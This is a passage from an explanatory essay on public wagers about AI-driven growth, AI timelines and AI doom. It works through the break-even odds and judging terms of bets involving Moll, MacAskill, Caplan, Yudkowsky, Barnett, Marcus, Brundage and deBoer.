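| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | | $240,000 |

The break-even probability is 60,000 / 300,000, or 20%.

The 15% is measured from the economy's previous peak, the highest quarter on record up to a year earlier, so that a recovery from a recession doesn't count as fast growth. In 1936, American output per person rose by 12% but was still below its 1929 level. A rebound of that kind would not win the bet even if it exceeded 15%. Moll posted this rule on August 15. MacAskill posted another the same day, requiring the population figure to count only human beings. If statisticians began to count AI systems as people, output per "person" could fall while AI was making everybody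 rich.

MacAskill's side wins as soon as the US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes a qualifying growth estimate for any quarter, which could be years before the deadline. Moll's side has to wait for the first estimate for the last quarter of 2033, due in early 2034. The bureau revises its estimates, so if a quarter's growth is first estimated at between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties will use the third estimate for that quarter. Later revisions won't change the result. The parties will pick a neutral arbiter if they need one.

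All amounts are in August 2026 dollars and will rise with consumer prices, so inflation can't reduce the payout's real value. No third party is holding the money, and the parties call the bet an honor commitment backed by reputation. If MacAskill wins, Moll will give the $40,000 to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks. The other bettors will take their winnings in cash.

Tabarrok called a bet a tax on bullshit, but he wrote in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) that he didn't think either side of this bet was bullshitting. He would side with Moll.

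If Moll cares only about money, his willingness to offer these odds shows only that he puts the chance below 20%. His writing suggests a much lower number. Three weeks later, Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, called growth above 10% a year "extremely unlikely" in the next ten to fifteen years and proposed 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. The bet has a higher threshold and a shorter period, so Moll should consider its event even less likely. He and Imas expect AI to improve enormously, but they think its effect on output will come with long delays.

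The forecasts they dispute include one by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could push growth to roughly 10–15% a year. MacAskill could still lose the bet even if Amodei is right. They also dispute a forecast by the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. If the economy doubled within a single year by 2033, growth would be many times what MacAskill needs to win.

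### The Caplan–Karnofsky bet

Karnofsky's bet with Caplan, on whether world output will quadruple or halve by 2044, has a similar break-even probability. Karnofsky risks $1,000 to win $5,000, so he should accept if he thinks his chance of winning is above 16.7%.

This 16.7% covers both a boom and a disaster. As Caplan explains, Karnofsky suspects that AI will change the economy dramatically but hasn't decided whether the changes will be good or bad. He could give each outcome a 10% chance and be happy with the bet. The terms also don't require AI to be the cause, so a nuclear war that halved world output would count. We therefore can't learn much from the odds about how likely Karnofsky thinks an AI boom is.

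Moll's bettors rely on an official statistic, but Caplan himself will judge his bet with Karnofsky. Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it "plausible" that output really reached either level, whatever the official figures show. Caplan has promised to count production that statisticians might leave out, such as goods that AI systems make in outer space for their own purposes. He chose three backup judges, starting with Tabarrok. If Caplan or Karnofsky dies before the bet is settled, nobody has to pay, but a backup judge will still name a winner. Otherwise the loser must pay and publicly concede within three months of a clear result. The amount will rise with consumer prices.

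The two bets also depend on different kinds of growth. Karnofsky would win if the world economy grew by a steady 7.2% a year from 2024 to 2044, but MacAskill wouldn't win if the American economy grew at that rate. If the American economy instead grew by 15% in a single year and then returned to normal, MacAskill would win and Karnofsky wouldn't.

### The growth record

American output per person grew by an average of 1.96% a year from 1947 to 2025, according to *U.S. Economic Growth* (Motahar, 2025), which uses the same data series as Moll's bet. At that pace, a 15% rise takes about seven years.

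The Census Bureau's *Selected Per Capita Income and Product Items* goes back to 1929. Output per person rose by 16.0% in 1941 and 17.1% in 1942, as the country armed for the Second World War, and in both years it was more than 15% above any earlier year. It rose by 14.9% in 1943. The table's largest postwar rise above a previous peak was 6.3%, in 1984. The table uses annual averages while Moll's bet compares quarters, but that difference could not plausibly close so wide a gap.

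No year since the Second World War has come near 15%. If we count the years from 1946 to 2025 as 80 failures, the constant-rate formula gives a probability of 8/89, or 9%, for at least one success from 2026 to 2033. That is less than half the break-even probability, and it is probably too high because the formula uses a uniform prior. Anyone taking MacAskill's side therefore needs a reason to think AI will make the coming years different from the past 80.

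Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, but that growth in total world output sped up greatly over the last 10,000. For most of that time, more output could support more people, who in turn produced more. Barnett thinks AI could restore this loop, since companies can copy software much faster than parents can raise children. Caplan replies that delays such as ten-year waits for building permits will remain.

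Some research on AI's possible effects on growth treats the bet's threshold as an extreme case. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic's research institute, presents three scenarios. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year. If the population grew at all, output per person would grow by slightly less than 15%, so even that scenario would fall just short of the threshold until growth sped up a little more. The paper doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

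### What else moves the line

The break-even formula assumes that a dollar won is worth as much to the bettor as a dollar lost. If each dollar won is worth only *k* times as much, the formula becomes:

break-even probability = *S* / (*S* + *kW*)

The table applies this to the fast-growth side of Moll's bet, changing one thing at a time.

| Assumption | *k* | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
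| A dollar is a dollar | 1 | 20% |
| A win would come four years before a loss, and money earns 3% a year after inflation | 1.13 | 18% |
| There is a 10% chance that the loser won't pay | 0.90 | 22% |
| The bettor's income grows with the economy, by 15% instead of 2%, and money matters less as people get richer | 0.89 | 22% |

The last row uses a common assumption in economics, that someone who is twice as rich gets half as much benefit from another dollar. One year of 15% growth doesn't make people rich enough for this to matter much, but it matters more in Karnofsky's bet. If the world economy grew by 3% a year without a boom, it would be 1.8 times its 2024 size in 2044. In the boom that wins him the bet, it would be four times its 2024 size. If his income kept pace, a dollar would be worth 45% as much to him when he won as when he lost, which would raise the break-even probability from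 17% to 31%.

Adjusting for consumer prices doesn't solve this problem. The $5,000 would buy as many groceries in 2044 as it does now, but that would matter little to a man four times as rich. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan describes a bet with Barnett that ties the payout to the stock market instead. Barnett wins if world output rises by 30% above its previous peak in any year before 2043. Caplan would then owe him the value of $2,000 invested on July 27, 2023 in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Otherwise Barnett owes Caplan the value of $500 invested the same way. If a boom raises share prices, Barnett's winnings should grow along with everyone else's wealth. The break-even probability is 20%, as in Moll's bet. Barnett had already made a similar bet with Ted Sanders, in which he also wins if world energy use jumps by 30%.

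Money could also become more valuable to the winner. In the extreme scenario Korinek and colleagues describe, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed and workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Someone who loses a job during an economic boom could badly need the winnings.

When the stakes are small, publicity can matter more than any of this. If Remmelt valued the attention from his bet at $1,000, he would have been willing to bet if he thought the chance of a crash was above 13.3%, instead of 16.7%. But if he had risked $50 to win $250, the same $1,000 of attention would have made the bet worth taking even if he was certain to lose. A commenter on the crash bet asked what the larger sum added, and another replied that small bets are cheap signals, while larger ones make people at least a little more serious. Someone else pointed out that $5,000 means more to a student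 than to a rich person. Remmelt says his income isn't high, so he was presumably taking a more serious risk than the dollar amount suggests.

Charitable plans for the winnings also make it harder to infer a bettor's beliefs from the odds. MacAskill's winnings would go to AI safety just when AI was transforming the economy, and he may think the money would do more good then than ever, or that it would come too late. Remmelt planned to pay someone to organise communities against weakened AI companies, and he described the bet as a hedge that would give him money when he would most want to spend it. A hedge can be worth buying even at an expected loss, just as people insure their houses without believing that a fire is likely.

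### Betting on the end of the world

A person who bets that AI will kill everyone can't collect if she is right. Caplan and Yudkowsky solved this in January 2017 by having the optimist pay first. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100. If AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by January 1, 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. According to the terms on Econlib, Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface, or if somebody deliberately destroys the world with an AI they control.

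In general, the optimist pays an amount *A* now and gets back *B* after *T* years if the world survives. Suppose that both people would want an extra return of *d* a year, after inflation, for putting off spending their money. The bet breaks even when the expected repayment, (1 − *p*) × *B*, equals *A* × (1 + *d*)^*T*. Rearranging gives:

break-even probability of doom = 1 − *A* × (1 + *d*)^*T* / *B*

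The pessimist should accept the bet if she thinks doom is likelier than the odds imply. In April 2026 Greg Colbourn took the same side as Yudkowsky in a new bet, receiving $250 from Caplan in return for $500 in 2030. Both pessimists owe twice what they received, but Colbourn has much less time between receiving the money and repaying it.

| Return wanted for waiting, per year | Yudkowsky, 13 years | Colbourn, 3.7 years |
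|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 39% |

The formula only works for people who would otherwise have spent the money. If Caplan had invested his $100 instead, the end of the world would have wiped out that investment too, so the chance of doom doesn't affect the comparison. All that matters is whether he could have doubled his money some other way in thirteen years. That takes a return of 5.5% a year after inflation, and Caplan wrote that he thought of the bet mainly as a wager that real interest rates would stay lower.

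The economist Scott Sumner made much the same point about Yudkowsky's side. In a comment, he asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since he wouldn't have to repay his mortgage after the end of the world either. A pessimist who can borrow from a bank at a lower rate gets the same benefit there. Sumner accepted that the bet made sense as a way for two well-known thinkers to put their predictions on record. Another commenter thought its value depended mostly on whether both men would remember to settle it.

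Yudkowsky warned readers not to take the bet as a firm statement of his views. He had lost two large bets in 2016, while Caplan had won all of his, so Yudkowsky, at least partly joking, asked Caplan to bet on the world's survival to exploit Caplan's luck. He added that people might still draw conclusions from his choice to ask only that the world last until 2030.

Colbourn's terms are harder to explain as an ordinary loan, because he is paying about 21% a year after inflation. He might have no cheaper way to borrow, or he might value the publicity. If neither is true, he must think doom is quite likely.

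Caplan says he has never met an AI doomer who was borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years, and that doomers who took their own view seriously obviously would. This would be a fair challenge to someone who is nearly certain of doom. But a person who gives doom a 30% chance still sees a 70% chance of having to repay the debt. Lenders also won't offer unlimited money to someone with no plan to earn it back.

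Economists have applied the same reasoning to whole markets. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer later or doubt they will be alive. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) explains that if enough investors held either belief, real interest rates would have to rise, even on government bonds with no direct connection to AI. But a rise in rates wouldn't show which outcome investors expect, and rates also rise for reasons unrelated to AI.

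### Whether bets reveal beliefs at all

The economist Noah Smith bet pizza dinners with two people on whether American inflation would go above 5% by July 2015. Brad DeLong gave him 50-to-1 odds that it wouldn't. Smith then took the opposite side with Patrick Chovanec, giving him 25-to-1 odds. If inflation went above 5%, Smith would win 50 dinners from DeLong and lose 25 to Chovanec. If it didn't, he would lose one to DeLong and win one from Chovanec. In *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013), he pointed out that he couldn't lose overall.

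Someone who saw only the DeLong bet would have concluded that Smith put the chance of high inflation above 1/51, or about 2%, and someone who saw only his other bet would have concluded that he put it below 1/26, or about 4%. But anyone would have been glad to hold both bets, whatever they believed about inflation, so together the bets showed nothing about what Smith thought.

Smith argued that the problem goes well beyond this trick, because the risk of a bet depends on everything else the bettor owns. Someone with a lot of cash in the bank loses from inflation, so a bet on high inflation could be insurance for them. Similarly, someone whose savings are mostly in AI companies might bet against an AI boom to have some money if the shares collapse. People also bet for fun or attention, and Smith admitted he partly wanted an excuse to visit a good pizza restaurant. He quoted Cowen's view that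 portfolios reveal beliefs, while bets reveal "personality traits and public posturing".

Caplan replied in Bet On It's *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* that nobody can work out a stranger's beliefs from their investments. Most people rarely change their portfolios, and Cowen has followed the same simple investment strategy for years, though he changes his mind a hundred times a day. Ordinary people also compartmentalize their decisions. They may think a little about inflation when choosing a pension fund, but they think about it a great deal when asked to bet on it. Caplan conceded that Smith's theory may hold for sophisticated investors.

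Cowen replied to Caplan on Marginal Revolution that if people rarely adjust their portfolios, they must be about equally happy with a wide range of them, so they can make a small bet without caring much whether it is a good one. He compared such bets to cheering for a sports team. He would look instead at whom people married and how they spend their money and time to find out what they really think. Tabarrok then took Caplan's side, pointing out that most bets are hard to hedge. Smith could cancel out his inflation bet because he found a second person who wanted the other side, but no financial market sells insurance against a bet like the one Tabarrok once made with Caplan on how an expert would answer a particular question.

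Smith reported some evidence that money makes people more honest. Noahpinion's *What does it even mean to "believe" something?* (2013) cites a study of factual questions on which supporters of different parties tend to disagree. When researchers offered money for correct answers, the gap between the parties shrank by 55%. It shrank by 80% in another experiment, which raised the odds of winning for a correct answer and paid a smaller reward for "don't know". Some people had apparently been giving their party's answer without fully believing it. A reader objected that respondents who want the money may give the answer they think the researchers believe. That is a problem in a laboratory, but it should matter less in a bet like Moll's, where the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes the answer.

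Smith still has no definition of belief that satisfies him. People differ in how much they dislike risk and losses, and someone who has just lost a job might turn down a bet they would have taken before, even if their view of the question hasn't changed. The crash bet avoids some of this difficulty because Remmelt and Marcus published their probabilities along with their stakes. Readers still have to trust those probabilities, but each man bet real money on terms consistent with the one he gave.

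People who refuse to bet may have other motives. A contributor to Econlib compares demanding a bet to boys daring a friend to pull a girl's ponytail and calling him afraid when he refuses, though he may just be polite. Dourado, in *Some points on betting*, accepts that people can hedge single bets and that someone as well known as Cowen must be tired of challenges. But he thinks a refusal still carries some information, because a person who expects to win gives up money by refusing.

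How much we can learn from a refused bet depends on the odds. Suppose a pundit says she is 90% sure of a prediction but turns down a $100 bet on it at even odds. By her own estimate, she is giving up an expected gain of $80, and a dislike of gambling could easily explain that. If she also refuses to risk $100 to win $900, she is giving up an expected gain of $800, and it becomes more likely that she isn't 90% sure.

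## Writing terms that can be judged

Two people can agree on fair odds and still make a useless bet if the event they choose has little to do with their disagreement. Some bettors choose a proxy, such as a test score or the unemployment rate, that is already published and should move with the thing they care about. Others name the capability itself, such as writing a great novel, and appoint a judge to decide whether AI has it.

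### Proxies and judged capabilities

Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, makes a forecast of each kind. One gives a 90% chance that, by the end of March 2027, AI agents will succeed at least half the time on software tasks that take people eight hours or more. Anyone can judge this forecast by looking up the results of METR's test.

The other forecast gives a 40% chance of an AI that can referee the touch-move rule in chess, which requires players to move a piece they have deliberately touched. Evaluators must agree that the AI is about as reliable as a careful human. It should miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations and give reasonable justifications in more than 90% of ambiguous cases. Someone still has to judge which violations are blatant and which justifications are reasonable before applying those percentages.

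Bettors who use a proxy have less to argue about, provided they choose the data carefully. Moll's growth bet, for example, relies on one named official series, and later revisions to the data can't change the result. But bettors who use a proxy may win or lose for the wrong reason. Traders have a rude name, "rulescuck", for someone who predicts events correctly but loses on a technicality, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*.

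Proxies for AI progress also tend to overstate it. Cotra chose her milestones for 2026 partly because they were easy to specify, and she notes in *Hurtling through 2026* that such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI. This is probably because developers can train a model on anything a computer can grade. Someone who bets that AI will fail a list of tests may therefore lose long before AI can do the work the tests were supposed to represent.

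When a bet is about a capability that someone has to judge, the outcome depends on the judge. Karnofsky trusts Caplan to judge their bet on world output, but strangers would probably want a third party.

### Seven milestones by 2026

In April 2022, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss the dangers of AI, put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%. Matthew Barnett, Caplan's opponent in the exam bet, and fellow researcher Tamay Besiroglu thought this was far too high. Their reply, *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed seven milestones and offered to bet up to $1,000, at even odds, that AI would reach no more than one of them by January 1, 2026. Barnett later reviewed the list and explained what he had got wrong.

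| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU | Scores were heading above 90%, and guessing alone gets 25% |
| One training run with over 10³⁰ calculations, or on hardware worth $1 billion at cloud prices | Computing power was doubling every six months, fast enough to get there |
| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems needed little insight |
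| Over 80% on the competition problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass the test's checks |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Probably easier than he had been led to think |
| A robot that washes dishes and puts them away at nearly human speed | He still thought he had been right |
| Tesla cars that drive themselves with less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive further than that in a lifetime, and the technology was already good |

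Two people took the bet. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 deadline. Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on a version that ran until 2030, so he needed to think that AI had more than a 75% chance of reaching at least two milestones by then. Barnett said at the time that he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but he took it because he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

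Barnett and Besiroglu wrote detailed conditions for each milestone. For the robot, a video or report had to show at least ten dishes and an error rate below 1%, and the robot could take no more than 120% of the time a person needs. If the bettors disagreed, they would email the first author of the research to ask whether the robot qualified. For the cars, Tesla itself had to report error rates, including the mistakes that a human driver had stepped in to prevent. However well the cars drove, they could not meet the milestone unless Tesla published these figures.

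All this detail didn't help with the bigger problem, that Barnett hadn't looked at the tests. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as very hard, and on a best score of only 6.9%. A few months after the offer, a Google model did far better. Barnett then downloaded the problems and found that an ordinary mathematics program could solve some of them. The 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, which was already old and small. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030.

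Barnett conceded on March 16, 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded on December 23, both more than two years before the first deadline. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett wrote that his AI timelines had been too long in general, and that he hadn't noticed that past trends already predicted he would lose unless progress slowed down a lot.

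The concessions look correct, since AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, and by then the leading models scored well over 90% on a widely used 500-problem sample of MATH. Barnett and Besiroglu had borrowed their conditions for the gold medal from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had his own disagreement with Yudkowsky about the Olympiad. According to Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano put the chance of a gold by 2025 at less than 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%.

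### What the seven milestones stood for

Readers complained that the offer didn't answer the post it was aimed at, because someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance has no obvious reason to accept a bet at even odds. Barnett replied that his milestones fell well short of AGI, so a person who expected AGI soon should give them much more than a 30% chance. One critic agreed that the milestones were somewhat more likely, but saw no obvious reason to put them as high as 70%.

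Some readers also doubted that an AI would have to pass these milestones to become dangerous. An AI that excelled at writing software might take over computer networks but still be unable to drive or unload a dishwasher, because those tasks depend on understanding video and controlling a body. In that case, two of the seven milestones would be poor indicators of the danger. Barnett answered that he would be baffled if AGI arrived while robots still couldn't wash dishes.

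After Barnett lost the bet, one of his opponents thought he should accept the original claim that dangerous AI was three to seven years away. Barnett replied that the answer depended on what people meant by AGI. In two years, his median date had moved from about 2030 to 2025 for AI that scores very highly on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 for AI that radically transforms human life.

This position is consistent, but the bet is a poor test of it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* makes the same point about forecasters in general. Some people expect human-level AI to take a long time because they think test scores will rise slowly, while others expect scores to rise quickly but don't think they mean much, so a bet on test scores can count against only the first group. When Barnett offered the bet, he wrote that he saw a huge gap between good test scores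 and a large economic effect, but he chose tests because both sides could agree on how to read them. He also said writing good bets about AI was "really damn hard" and invited his critics to try.

### At most one of seven

Barnett and Besiroglu had to worry about the length of their list as well as what was on it. Suppose each milestone has the same chance *p* of happening, and that they are independent. The chance that no more than one happens is the chance of none plus the chance of exactly one:

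chance of at most one = (1 − *p*)⁷ + 7*p*(1 − *p*)⁶

If *p* is 20%, this comes to 58%, and it falls to 50% when *p* is about 23%. Someone could believe that every milestone on the list was much more likely to fail than to happen and still expect to lose a bet at even odds.

The milestones were not independent, however, because better language models would help with at least four of them. To see what difference this makes, suppose there is a 25% chance that AI progress is fast, in which case each milestone has a 65% chance. Otherwise progress is slow, and each has a 5% chance. The overall chance for each is still 20%:

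(0.25 × 65%) + (0.75 × 5%) = 20%

If progress is fast, the formula gives a 0.9% chance of at most one milestone. If it is slow, the chance is 95.6%. The overall chance is therefore:

(0.25 × 0.9%) + (0.75 × 95.6%) = 72%

Barnett and Besiroglu's chance of winning has risen from 58% to 72%, although no milestone has become less likely. More of the successes are now concentrated in the fast world, where they would lose whether AI reached three milestones or seven, and fewer fall in the slow world. The table adds a second case in which each milestone has a 50% chance overall, with 80% in a fast world and 20% in an equally likely slow one.

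| How the milestones are linked | At most one, if each has a 20% chance | At most one, if each has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 58% | 6% |
| Partly linked by the pace of AI | 72% | 29% |
| All happen or none do | 80% | 50% |

At even odds, the bet could make sense for someone who gave each milestone a 40% chance, as long as they thought the milestones would nearly always arrive together. If they thought the milestones were independent, they would put their chance of winning at only 16%.

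A shared cause also makes early results more informative. In the 20% example, if the milestones are independent and AI reaches one particular milestone, the chance that it reaches at least one of the other six is 74%. If they share a cause, the first success is evidence that progress is fast, and the chance rises to 86%. Barnett was therefore right to treat the jump in MATH scores as bad news for more than one milestone on his list, although he attributed most of the jump to MATH being easy.

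### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known critic of generative AI (not the Marcus of the crash bet), tried to avoid narrow tests in his bet. On December 30, 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI two months earlier, agreed in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

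Brundage needs a chance of winning above 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%, to expect to come out ahead. The two men noted that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence and that readers shouldn't infer Marcus's beliefs from them. They also promised to donate their own stakes whoever wins, so the result will determine only who chooses the charities that receive the $22,000.

Early forecasters thought Brundage had made a bad bet. In January 2025, the 54 people who had answered the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance of winning. At that probability, his expected loss was more than $16,000.

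Marcus took the tasks from lists he had published in 2023 and 2024. He and Brundage left out cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and other physical tasks because they didn't want the bet to depend on advances in hardware and Brundage had paid less attention to robots. They agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general. The table shows a likely verdict on the systems of late 2026.

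| Task | Likely verdict |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about the plot and characters | Disputed |
| Answer questions about a new novel, including what it leaves unsaid | Probably met |
| Write short biographies and obituaries as good as those in *The New York Times*, with nothing made up | Disputed |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Disputed |
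| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Disputed |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Disputed |
| Write Pulitzer-quality books, both fiction and non-fiction | Probably not met |
| Write Oscar-quality screenplays | Probably not met |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-quality scientific discoveries | Disputed |
| Turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Probably met |

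Marcus and Brundage amended the mathematics task, which brought it close to an ordinary test. The original wording covered "arbitrary" proofs from the literature. The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it and discussed them with Ernest Davis, who had written the task. A short paper can depend on thousands of pages of earlier work that nobody has translated into computer-checkable form. Under the amended version, the AI gets 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, which may rely only on results in the existing libraries or a limited amount of further reading. Marcus and Brundage left the page limit for that reading to be announced. The AI has to succeed on all 20 papers. If it had a 95% chance of succeeding on each one, and the results were independent, it would pass only 36% of the time.

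The computer-checked Riemann proof suggests that AI can now do this kind of translation on a huge scale. The judges might still want to see the 20 papers, since people and machines wrote the Riemann code for a single problem.

The science task has no such test. AI has solved two of the most famous problems in mathematics, but there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so the judges will have to decide whether a proof counts as a scientific discovery. They will also have to decide how much human involvement is too much. Levent Alpöge found the Riemann proof together with Claude, so Marcus could reasonably say it took more than "little" human help. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem may be a better candidate, though some experts think it exploits a loophole.

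Cotra collected evidence on video games that both men could use. In May 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June a newer model, Fable, finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, which may not be far from a ten-year-old's time. Marcus could reply that these are old games with plenty of guides online, while the task is about new ones. AI agents struggled more with *Slay the Spire*, a strategy card game. Using software written for the game, they won six of ten attempts on the lowest difficulty but none of 21 two levels higher. The task requires only "the basics", though, so six wins in ten might be enough.

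In the same post, Cotra described the writing of AI agents as still poor, which counts against Brundage on the books and screenplays. He can fail those two tasks and still win the bet, but only if he wins all eight others. If he has a 90% chance on each of the eight and they are independent, his chance of winning them all is 0.9⁸, or 43%, less than half of the 91% he needs to justify the odds. To reach 91%, he would need almost 99% on each. A general improvement in AI would help with most of the tasks at once, so his real chance would be better than independence suggests, but it can't be higher than his chance on the hardest of the eight.

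One early reader told Marcus that he had got a good deal, because the books, screenplays and discoveries require much more than AGI. Very few people could do any of these tasks. *2025 in AI predictions* also records a shorter-term forecast by Marcus that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

### The judges' job

Marcus and Brundage will choose a panel of judges by mutual agreement. The judges can consult anyone they like and take months to decide. They will judge what is feasible by the end of 2027, since Marcus and Brundage don't want a task to fail only because no company expected to profit from trying it. The judges may therefore have to credit AI with an ability that nobody has demonstrated.

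Under the terms, a task should take no more than about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Developers can tailor a system to a task to some extent, since people also have to study screenplays before writing one, but they can't use ten completely separate systems. Without these limits, Brundage could count a billion-dollar machine that only wrote obituaries.

Several of the tasks would be much easier to judge if the terms included numbers. A single invented case in a thousand legal briefs might or might not count as a failure. A program can pass every test its users think of and still contain a bug. Marcus and Brundage chose to trust sensible judges rather than write a rule for every situation, which is probably fairer than using a bad rule. But this makes the bet harder for outsiders to forecast, because they have to predict the judges' decisions as well as the technology.

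### Seventeen conditions by February 2029

The essayist Freddie deBoer distrusts terms such as AGI and wanted to bet on economic statistics instead. In February 2026 he offered Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and helped write *AI 2027*, a $5,000 bet that AI would not seriously disrupt the American economy within three years. He listed 17 conditions and promised to pay if any of them was false on February 14, 2029.

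Alexander did not accept the deadline but was willing to make the same bet for 2036. *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026) quotes his reply that his median date for AGI was in the early 2030s and that large economic effects might take a few more years. Traders have since been forecasting the original bet as if the two men had agreed to it. The table lists eleven of the conditions, with April 2026 prices from Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"*.

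| For deBoer to win | Price |
|---|---|
| No occupational category loses half its jobs | 71% |
| Productivity grows by no more than 8% in any year and 20% over three years | 78% |
| The top 1% receive less than 35% of income | 85% |
| Software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers together lose no more than 45% of their jobs | 85% |
| Output is between 30% lower and 35% higher than in February 2026 | 86% |
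| The S&P 500 is between 60% lower and 225% higher | 87% |
| At least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 are in the labour force | 87% |
| Professional and business services lose no more than 35% of their jobs | 87% |
| Unemployment is no higher than 18% | 89% |
| Inflation averages between −2% and 18% a year | 89% |
| The five largest companies make up no more than 65% of the S&P 500's value | 91% |

The other six conditions concern profit margins, inequality, household incomes, the extra pay that graduates earn, and wages in computing.

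Most of these limits are very wide. The S&P 500 fell by about 57% between its peak in 2007 and its low in 2009, and even that fall would not have lost deBoer the bet. One trader complained that deBoer would count growth just inside the limits as normal, even though it would be unprecedented. The productivity limit is tighter. If output per person rose by 15% in a year, as MacAskill has bet it will, deBoer would almost certainly lose on productivity, even if total output stayed within its 35% limit.

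His condition about occupational categories is the weakest because he didn't say which categories he meant. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) sorts jobs into 23 major groups, which contain more than 800 detailed occupations. A trader on Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* pointed to interpreters and translators, a detailed occupation that AI already threatens. If each category independently had a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing half its jobs within three years, the chance of this happening to at least one would be about 2% for 23 groups and 55% for 800 occupations.

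Several people noticed the problem. Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, warned that deBoer could lose the bet because a tiny job category shrank from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. zeshen, in *zeshen's Shortform*, sided with deBoer on every condition except the one about job categories. A short clause requiring a category to have at least a million jobs would have fixed the problem.

The terms have other gaps. DeBoer names the BLS as the source for many of the job and wage figures, but he doesn't say whose estimate of the top 1%'s income he would use, although economists disagree about it. Official output figures are quarterly, so there is no official level for February 2026. One trader misread the condition on computing wages, "not more than 60% lower", as a fall of 40%. It means wages must stay at least 40% of their current level.

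### When every condition has to hold

A bet that requires 17 conditions to hold can be risky even if each condition sets a wide limit. Suppose each has a 95% chance of holding. If they are independent, the chance that they all hold is 0.95¹⁷, or about 42%, so deBoer would be more likely to lose than to win. If they all hold or fail together, the chance is 95%. His chance of winning is lowest if no two conditions can fail together, because the 17 separate 5% chances of failure then add up to 85%, leaving him a 15% chance of winning.

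However the 17 conditions are linked, deBoer's chance of winning all of them can't be higher than his chance of winning the one he is least likely to win, because winning them all includes winning that one. This limit gives a quick check on Manifold's prices.

| How the conditions are linked | All hold, if each is at 95% | All hold, at Manifold's prices |
|---|---|---|
| No two ever fail together, as far as possible | 15% | 0% |
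| Independent | 42% | 8% |
| Linked as closely as possible | 95% | 71% |

Manifold's separate market on the whole bet stood at 61% in February 2026. That was below the 71% ceiling from April, though the two prices come from different dates, and far above the 8% that independence would give. Traders evidently thought the conditions were closely linked, which makes sense because an AI boom strong enough to break one would probably break several. A bot that comments on Manifold estimated a fair price of 85–90% for the whole bet, which would require the occupational condition to have at least an 85% chance too.

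The separate prices are probably too low for the safest conditions. The market price implied an 8% chance that the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, would reach 0.60, which would be an enormous change in three years. A trader who bet against this at 92% in April 2026 and won would earn only about 3% a year in play money, so hardly anyone has a reason to correct the price. One trader thought that almost none of the conditions had more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing. If that is right for 16 of them, together they add at most 1.6 percentage points of risk, and the outcome of the bet depends almost entirely on how one category is defined.

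Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning the three-year bet, setting aside the occupational problem, but he expects many or all of the limits to break within six or eight years. Alexander's answer was similar, so deBoer could win without proving either of them wrong. To test the disagreement, they would have to accept a much later end date.

### Shocks that have nothing to do with AI

None of deBoer's conditions mentions AI. A war, a pandemic or a financial crisis could break one of them, and he would have to pay Alexander even if AI had played no part. In a comment on Kling's post, deBoer wrote that he had found it very hard to set limits that would protect him from such events. Readers had mocked his 18% limit on unemployment as impossibly high, but he pointed out that unemployment had reached about 15% only a few years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI.

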